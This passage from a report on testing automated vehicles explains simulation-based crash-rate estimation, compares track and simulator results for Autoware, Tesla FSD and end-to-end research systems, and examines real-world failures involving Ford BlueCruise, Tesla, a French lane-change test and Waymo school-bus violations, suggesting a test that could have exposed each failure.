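The researchers first simulate ordinary traffic. Their simulated drivers behave like people in recorded traffic and have a small chance of failing to notice one of their six nearest neighbours for a while. These lapses cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and similar mistakes. The researchers then adjust the chances of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles real records. With only simulated humans driving, there are 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash data.

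Ordinary traffic is too safe to test a car efficiently, so the simulation changes it as the car drives. For each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle, it calculates

V = (chance that a human would do this) × (chance that it would cause a crash)

It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. All the others drive normally.

Counting the resulting crashes directly would make the car look far too dangerous. A statistical method called importance sampling corrects for this by giving each lap a weight:

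crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ WᵢAᵢ, where Wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

n is the number of laps, and Aᵢ is 1 if lap i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that lap's events in ordinary traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered traffic.

Suppose another driver runs a red light in one lap out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those laps and in no others. The car's true crash rate is therefore one per 50,000 laps. A tester simulates 1,000 laps and has another driver run a red light in half of them.

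| | Laps | Crashes | Weight of each lap | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver runs a red light | 500 | 100 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Nobody runs a red light | 500 | 0 | 0.9999 / 0.5 ≈ 2 | 0 |

Dividing 0.02 by 1,000 laps gives the correct rate of 0.00002 crashes per lap, or one crash per 50,000 laps. The tester would need about 5.5 million ordinary laps for an equally precise estimate.

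The method works only if the tester knows how often people run red lights. If people run them twice as often as the tester assumed, the estimate will be half the true rate. Crashes in ordinary conditions also greatly affect the estimate. In the example, a single crash in a lap without a red-light runner would count as much as 10,000 crashes in laps with one and make the estimate about 100 times higher.

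The Michigan simulation uses a model of human driving to estimate which manoeuvres are likely to cause a crash. It therefore concentrates on situations that people would find difficult. If an automated vehicle has a weakness that people don't share, the simulation may need many more laps to reveal it.

### One crash in 332 miles

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of Mcity's simulated streets, which have traffic lights and roundabouts. Liu and colleagues estimate its crash rate at 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. Both versions of the study give the same estimate from the same number of laps, so the researchers probably ran this part only once.

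The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the human figure excludes unreported crashes and the simulated figure includes contacts at under 5 mph. If 60% of human crashes go unreported, Autoware's rate would still be about 400 times the human rate. But Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The laps also exposed three faults, which are probably more useful to an engineer than the crash rate. In one, at a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a vehicle that had edged in slightly, but an error then left the car stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed set of cases could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

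Another fault was that, when Autoware had priority, it did not react to a vehicle forcing its way in until that vehicle was already in its path. This caused several crashes. Even with the right of way, most human drivers would slow down for someone who was clearly not going to stop.

In the remaining case, Autoware was turning left on a green light and stopped in the middle of the junction to give way to a cross-street vehicle that faced a red light. Its forecasts did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that the vehicle would drive straight through. Autoware's manual lists this as a known limitation.

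The researchers also bypassed perception in this part, so all three are failures of judgement. If Autoware had used its own sensors, it would have had the same faults and probably some perceptual failures.

The group also repeated some laps on the physical track with a real Lincoln running Autoware and simulated traffic around it. Here too, the researchers gave the software the correct positions of the other vehicles, so they did not test the car's cameras and lidar. In one lap, a virtual vehicle ran a red light while the Lincoln had a green one. The Lincoln slowed down but still hit the other vehicle.

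### Ten passes by a Tesla

The only commercial product in the study was Tesla's Full Self-Driving, version 12.5.5, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Liu and colleagues tested it in a Model 3 on the real track at about 20 mph. A dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and a child-sized dummy crossed away from any crosswalk. Robotic platforms moved both dummies, and the Tesla had to detect them with its own cameras.

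The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with each dummy, with at least one at each risk level. It succeeded at the same two skills that Autoware failed badly in simulation, so this is a good result as far as it goes. But if the ten cases count as identical trials, the highest failure rate compatible with ten passes at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

For either dummy alone, with five passes, the limit is about 45%. Since the cases differed in difficulty, even these figures are only approximate.

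Small samples are especially likely to miss narrow weaknesses. Autoware failed only three of its 72 cases with vehicles turning right. An examiner who chose five of the 72 at random would miss all three failures about 80% of the time and pass Autoware. The researchers describe the Tesla runs as a demonstration that the method works on a real car, and the results should not be read as more than that. The 2025 version of the study reports the same ten runs, so Tesla's software has probably changed a good deal since they took place.

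### Cases with a guaranteed way out

Another method, CCTest, looks for the hardest cases in which a car can still drive safely. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied it to four end-to-end research systems: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. The systems drove in the Carla simulator using simulated sensor data, so their failures could come from perception or judgement.

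At a crossing with a yield sign, the car can safely wait if it has room to brake. It can safely go if

distance of the arriving vehicle ≥ that vehicle's speed × time the car needs to clear the crossing

The automated vehicle also needs enough room to stop behind any vehicle ahead. InterFuser has a top speed of 5 m/s and takes about 4.8 seconds to clear a 20-metre crossing from a standstill. If an approaching vehicle is also travelling at 5 m/s, InterFuser can safely cross only if that vehicle is at least 24 metres away. CCTest concentrates its tests on distances near such limits. The same software drives both moving vehicles, so a collision is always the fault of the system under test.

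With gaps of 5 to 15 metres, InterFuser usually entered the crossing anyway, and both vehicles were in it at the same time. The researchers compared the four systems with earlier results for four modular systems, including Autoware.

| Situation | Four end-to-end systems | Four modular systems |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait safely and go safely | All could wait safely and go safely |
| Changing lanes | Three were too cautious | One was too cautious |
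| Crossing at a yield sign | None waited safely | Three waited safely |
| Crossing at traffic lights | None could both wait and go safely | Three could do both |

LMDrive also often turned right at crossings when its route went straight on, and it sometimes ended up on the pavement. But Li and colleagues consider the overall failure rates of the two groups comparable. Results from eight research and simulator systems are also a poor guide to how commercial ones would perform.

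Each end-to-end system failed at least one case after succeeding in a harder one. In one merging case, five attempts by InterFuser produced a safe merge, a safe wait and two kinds of collision. Some of this variation comes from Carla, which can produce different sensor data for the same scene. Even so, these results are a good reason to doubt that a system that passes one case will pass all similar ones. For end-to-end systems, the Michigan test probably needs more runs per case and more easy cases than its formula suggests.

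CCTest also misses some failures because it tests only critical moments. At traffic lights, it starts each case just as the light turns yellow, and a system that always goes will pass every case in which going is safe. InterFuser and MILE appeared to do well, but a simple check showed that they also drove through lights that were already red.

CCTest also measures each system against its own abilities. A slow car gets a larger gap and a car with weak brakes gets more room to stop, so the results cannot show whether the car is quick enough for real traffic. The Michigan test measures cars against human braking and road grip, which is a better choice for a licence.

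Li and colleagues also ran the four systems through the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking based on longer routes. Its score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that safely completes half the route. The penalties also apply regardless of fault, although other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic. Transfuser came second despite causing the most accidents in such traffic. A licence should not depend on a single score in which distance completed can make up for collisions.

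### Gaming and realism

Liu and colleagues argue that random traffic in the second part makes it harder for developers to tune a system to the test, because no two laps are the same. This protects against memorising a route, but developers could still train a system on the open-source simulator until it copes with that simulator's version of human error. The first part is easier to game because the other vehicle never reacts and always follows the same kind of path. Besides keeping some cases secret, an examiner could have the other vehicle react in some of them.

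An even simpler way to avoid collisions is to barely move, as the driving model did in the trial with a child dummy on a rope. The Michigan researchers already record excessive caution. A real licence test should fail a car that is cautious beyond some limit, as an examiner can fail a person who hesitates too much.

A less obvious problem with the first part is that a faster car can avoid cases that a slower one has to pass. The examiner cannot control how fast the car drives, so the risk level of each case depends on the car's normal speed. Suppose a child steps out 12 metres ahead. A car at 20 mph needs to brake at about 3.3 m/s², which makes the case medium-risk. A car at 30 mph needs about 7.5 m/s², so the case counts as infeasible and is dropped, even though the car's speed made the collision unavoidable. Like the reference driver models, this part of the test overlooks how a careful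 driver approaches a hazard. The second part covers whole trips and could catch this mistake, but its example crashes are all with other vehicles.

The simulated tests also assume daylight and no rain or snow. Bypassing perception makes failures of judgement easy to identify, but Autoware's score therefore does not reflect how it handles dark roads, flashing lights or reflective clothing. Liu and colleagues say that future tests could feed the software realistic simulated camera images. Those images would need checking against real ones, since software may fail on a simulated pedestrian for reasons that do not apply to a real one. For now, running the first part on a track with the car's own sensors is more reliable. At five minutes each, its 2,349 runs would take about 200 hours.

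### Whether to make the test compulsory

Liu and colleagues at Michigan want independent organisations to run tests like theirs. They argue that companies disclose little about their own safety tests and that outsiders often cannot see the procedures. They cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers said they would trust an automated vehicle enough to ride in it.

Unlike Europe and China, the United States has let companies certify their own vehicles. A 2022 European Union regulation requires an authority to check a manufacturer's safety evidence and test a fully automated vehicle before approving it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation but leaves much of the detail to later rules.

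The argument over a compulsory test is partly about which kind of evidence to trust. A written safety case, which the new United Nations framework favours over fixed tests, can cover far more than any examination, including how a company handles updates and learns from incidents. But the company writes it, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether it is thorough or merely persuasive. An examination sets every company the same task and produces a result that others can check, though people may overestimate what a pass shows.

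Millions of miles on real roads are better evidence about common crashes than a few hundred staged cases, and companies with large driverless fleets could also object to a compulsory test on this ground. But those miles are not better evidence about rare conditions, and a new company has no such record. The test would therefore be most useful before a company removes its safety drivers, when it has the least evidence from the road.

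Legislators would still need to decide what a failure means. Under the Michigan rule, a vehicle fails the whole test if it has a single collision in 2,349 runs, and many human drivers would probably fail too. A more sensible rule would refuse a licence for any failure in a low-risk case and compare performance in harder cases with that of an attentive driver. Autoware would also have failed by that standard, because it hit pedestrians whom almost any driver would have avoided.

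## What crashes and failures in service reveal

Cars on public roads meet conditions that no examiner anticipated, and after a crash investigators can sometimes recover the data the software recorded. Crash records from millions of cars can also show whether a system prevents injuries, which a track test cannot. A useful question about each failure described here is whether a tester could have staged the condition beforehand.

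### Pedestrian braking and injuries

Automatic emergency braking often fails to respond to pedestrians on test tracks, especially at night, yet it appears to prevent many injuries. UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, compared General Motors vehicles with and without pedestrian braking and found that those with it had 35% fewer crashes in which the front of the vehicle injured a pedestrian. General Motors listed the equipment on about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024, and UMTRI matched the list to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states.

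Pedestrian braking should not affect how often other drivers hit a car from behind, so UMTRI used the number of those crashes, instead of miles, to estimate how much each group of vehicles was on the road. Suppose vehicles without pedestrian braking injured 100 pedestrians for every 10,000 times they were hit from behind, and vehicles with it injured 65. The reduction is then 1 − 65/100, or 35%. UMTRI also adjusted for the driver's age, the light, the weather, the speed limit and other details in the police reports.

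This method would exaggerate the benefit if sudden automatic braking caused more cars to be hit from behind. If it raised those crashes by 5%, the true reduction would be about 32% rather than 35%. People who buy cars with pedestrian braking may also drive more carefully in ways that police reports do not record. UMTRI's summary gives no margin of error for the 35%. General Motors is a partner in the research. Because pedestrian crashes are rare, the count includes those with only a "possible" injury. The figure may therefore not hold for deaths.

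Even so, a system can achieve a reduction of this size and still perform poorly on a track. A Chevrolet Malibu, a General Motors car slightly newer than those in the study, avoided AAA's dummy in every daytime run but in only one of five night runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing. Suppose half of all pedestrian injury crashes happen in daylight and half in the dark. A system that prevented 55% of the daylight crashes but only 15% of those in the dark would prevent 35% overall. It can also prevent an injury without avoiding the collision, by slowing the car before impact.

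Emergency braking adds to whatever the driver does. It prevents injuries the driver alone would have caused, so even an unreliable system helps as long as drivers don't start to depend on it.

### Stationary cars at motorway speed

Two drivers in fatal crashes in early 2024 relied too much on automation, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both were driving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a level 2 driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to watch the road.

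In San Antonio, Texas, one of the Fords was travelling at about 75 mph at night when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, the other was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota that had broken down in front. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash.

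The Philadelphia car stored data from the last two seconds before impact. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, it was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. It did not register the stationary Hyundai until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 metres away. Even with full braking from that moment, it would have hit the Hyundai at about 60 mph.

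The system did not request braking. Its camera had not identified a threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone, and the software had too little confidence in it to brake. The system requested a driver warning only in the last 0.2 seconds. The San Antonio car recorded less data, so it is unclear whether its sensors detected the Honda.

This tendency not to brake was partly deliberate. Radar also picks up bridges and road signs, which software can mistake for stopped cars, and braking hard for a sign at motorway speed could cause a crash. Ford therefore designed BlueCruise's cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, a limit it did not mention in the owner's manual. Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but it had a high criterion, in signal detection terms. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to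 detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark.

People also become worse at noticing hazards when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which participants could detect an obvious hazard from less than half a second of road footage when half the scenes contained one. When hazards appeared in only 1% of scenes, participants missed 57% of them.

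But both Ford drivers had more than half a second. In San Antonio, the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford driver, who was probably following directions to a charging station on the car's screen, looked at the road for a total of about one second in the last five. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

The Philadelphia driver was drunk, with an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 (the legal limit is 0.08), and was probably using her phone. At her speed, the Hyundai would have been in view for about five seconds at most, and the car that swerved must have blocked part of that view. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds, which the NTSB considered enough for an attentive driver to start avoiding the Hyundai. The lower speed would also have kept the car below the cruise control's 65 mph cut-off.

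The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. A camera in each car was supposed to detect such inattention. It gave an alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver got two alerts in the last 30 seconds and kept looking at the screen. In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking ahead because it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of it.

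Testers could have tested both conditions beforehand. The Mach-E had done well in the standard emergency-braking tests, but those with a stopped car ahead only went up to 25 mph in the United States and 50 mph in Europe. Raising the approach speed in steps, by day and at night, would have shown the speed at which the Mach-E stopped responding. Testing the driver monitoring would have been even cheaper, since it requires only a parked or slow-moving car, a phone, and someone to look at the phone.

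A US rule due to apply to most new cars from September 2029 covers part of this gap. It requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph, day and night, and to at least activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites a study in which slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

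In its March 2026 report, the NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles and limit how far the system can exceed the speed limit. The NTSB cannot enforce either recommendation.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, also a driver-assistance system, depends on cameras. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the inquiry began in 2024, after a Tesla using the system killed a pedestrian, and now covers 3.2 million vehicles.

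NHTSA (2026) upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In several crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA counts nine incidents, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and is examining six more.

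Tesla has since updated the software, but its own analysis suggested that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine. The inquiry was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Nine incidents among 3.2 million cars do not give a failure rate, because the number of miles those cars drove into glare or fog is unknown. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. People crash in fog and low sun too, but these incidents are troubling because the system seems both to have perceived the road poorly and to have failed to detect this in time. An attentive driver dazzled by the sun knows it and can slow down.

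A tester could measure both faults in a hall that simulates fog and low sun, like the one ADAC used for its dummy tests. The car would follow a dummy vehicle through fog that the tester thickens with each run. The tester would record two thresholds, the visibility at which the car loses the vehicle ahead and the visibility at which it warns the driver. The warning must leave the driver time to take over. At 45 mph, a driver who needs three seconds to do so travels 60 metres. People would also drive through the same fog for comparison.

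### Assisted lane changes on a French motorway

Most failures in service come to light through crashes or complaints. *Beyond the Proving Ground* (Cellina, Kriston and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a targeted test on a public motorway. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested one production car with driver assistance that can change lanes.

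Under UN Regulation No. 79, the car should abandon a lane change if a vehicle approaching from behind in the next lane is too close when the car reaches the lane marking. The minimum distance is

S = 0.4Δv + Δv²/(2 × 3) + v × 1 second

where v is the car's speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling. The first two terms are the distance the other vehicle gains while its driver reacts and then brakes gently, at 3 m/s². The third leaves a one-second gap at the end. If the car is travelling at 110 km/h and the other vehicle at 130 km/h, the minimum is about 38 metres. If both are travelling at 110 km/h, it is about 31 metres.

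In March 2026, the researchers tested a car on the A31 between Dijon and Nancy at speeds from 100 to 130 km/h. A second car, with a lidar on its roof, approached in the next lane. A third followed the test car to keep other traffic away, and its position marked where to start the lane change.

| Result | Lane changes |
|---|---|
| Started | 27 |
| Abandoned or refused by the car | 9 |
| Completed | 18 |
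| Completed with the other vehicle measured as too close | 6 |
| Of those six, too close at 99% confidence | 3 |

The lidar did not track the other vehicle in three of the completed lane changes. The car broke the distance rule in six of the 15 that the researchers could measure. It also refused some lane changes that the rule would have allowed.

All six cases involved small speed differences, for which the rule requires little more than the one-second gap. They breached a safety margin but were not near-crashes. None felt dangerous to the people in the cars, and a driver behind would have had to brake only slightly, if at all. The researchers could time when the car crossed the lane marking only to the nearest second, but this matters less when the speeds are similar. If the other vehicle is closing at 5 km/h, the gap changes by only 1.4 metres in a second.

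For this situation, the approval process requires only one track test, at below 100 km/h, so a car could pass it and still behave like this on a motorway. Cellina and colleagues did not test the same car on a track, so their results show a gap in the approval test but don't show that the car behaves differently on tracks and roads. A track test at 110 km/h with a small speed difference might well have revealed the problem. But carmakers often restrict such systems to particular motorways, and an independent tester would then need the manufacturer's help to use one on a track.

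The results don't show whether the car misjudged the distance or its software accepted a shorter gap because the other vehicle was approaching slowly. A tester could find out by keeping the gap the same and changing only the closing speed. If the car waits for a fast-approaching vehicle but goes ahead of a slow one, it probably detected both, and the fault is one of judgement.

### Stopped school buses

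Waymo's automated driving system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA. A record that long can support claims about common types of crash, but even a perfect comparison of crash rates would have missed Waymo's trouble with school buses, which caused no crashes.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street.

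NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. This caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off. This is a clear failure of judgement, since the car had detected the bus and already started to yield.

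Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault. The fleet probably drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, so there was roughly one known citation per 1.5 million miles. There were probably more violations, because not every violation leads to a citation.

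A test with a parked school bus could have found this, but only if it lasted long enough. An examiner who moved on once the car stopped would have passed it. The bus has to keep its lights on for as long as a real bus does, and the car has to be where its software might classify it as blocking the bus. The examiner would also have to repeat the test after every software release, because a pass in July would have been out of date by September. Under the Michigan examination's rule, which counts only collisions as failures, the car could have driven past the bus and still passed.

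The violations continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

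The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question, but a remote worker gave the wrong answer. A test of the car alone could not have found that error. Waymo or a regulator would also have to test the remote workers, by showing them camera images of buses with and without active signals, giving them only as much time as they would have on the job, and counting both the signals they missed and those they reported when there were none. A tester could also have a remote worker deliberately give a wrong answer, to check whether the car relies on it when it shouldn't.

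Five other vehicles also passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that the company's vehicles are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). That may be true on average, but an attentive driver who had stopped for the bus would have stayed stopped until the bus retracted its stop arms.

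The case is still open. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

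The later incidents may mean that Waymo found only one of several causes. Some may also have come to light because schools were watching more closely, with buses that can carry cameras to film passing cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA intends to identify what caused the later incidents. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

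### Unlit traffic lights

In December 2025, a major power failure in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic, which Lung and Carlson attribute to confusion over the missing signals. Californian drivers are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign in every direction, so this was probably a failure of judgement. The cars needed to work out whose turn it was, which may take a long time at a busy junction if a car waits until it is certain.

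An examiner can recreate this condition by switching off the traffic lights at a test-track junction and having other cars arrive from each side. The Michigan examination already includes 40 cases with a traffic light, so a case with the light off would be easy to add. The test should fail a car that drives straight through or doesn't move within a reasonable time.

A track test of one car at one junction would not reproduce a citywide power cut, though. If cars ask remote workers for help at a dead signal, as the car in Austin did at the school bus, a single car might get an answer in seconds. When signals fail across a city, hundreds of cars could ask at once and overwhelm the workers. A company could test for this by simulating its whole fleet or running a drill with its remote workers.

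### A child between queued cars

A crash in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 closely resembles the case of the child behind a parked van. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. Five vehicles were queuing at a junction near an elementary school. A child got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle ahead, into the path of a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her with its front, near the right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

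A car travelling at 17 mph needs about 8 metres to stop if it reacts within half a second and brakes firmly, at 7 m/s². If the child came into view less than 8 metres away, better detection would not have prevented the collision. An attentive driver might still have avoided it by passing the queue more slowly, knowing that children near a school often get out of cars and cross without looking. Other drivers would have passed at 17 mph or faster. The NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating, and neither has yet said whether the car was at fault.

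The staged test for the parked van would suit this scene too, including the comparison of the car's approach speed with that of careful drivers.

### Which tests could have exposed the failures

None of these conditions is unusual, and even without hindsight, a list of what human drivers are expected to handle would have included most of them. The details that triggered the failures, such as how long a bus stays stopped, would have been much harder to guess.

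| Condition | System | Failure | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, at night and over 70 mph | Driver assistance (Ford) | Perceptual in Philadelphia; unclear in San Antonio | Approach a dummy car at increasing speeds, by day and at night |
| Driver looking at a screen or phone | Driver monitoring (Ford) | Perceptual | Hold up a phone in front of the driver; alternate long looks away with brief glances at the road |
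| Glare, fog or dust | Driver assistance (Tesla) | Perceptual, still under investigation | Thicken fog in steps and compare when the car loses the vehicle ahead with when it warns the driver |
| Vehicle close behind in the next lane, at a similar speed | Driver assistance (car tested in France) | Unclear | Keep the gap the same and vary the closing speed |
| School bus with its signals on, before the update | Automated driving system (Waymo) | Judgement | Stage a full-length bus stop after every software release |
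| School bus with its signals on, 12 January 2026 | Automated driving system and remote worker (Waymo) | Remote worker's error | Show remote workers buses with and without active signals |
| Traffic lights out across a city | Automated driving system (Waymo) | Probably judgement | An unlit junction for one car; no track test for the whole fleet |
| Child emerging between queued cars | Automated driving system (Waymo) | Not established | Pull out a hidden child dummy, and compare the car's approach speed with that of careful drivers |
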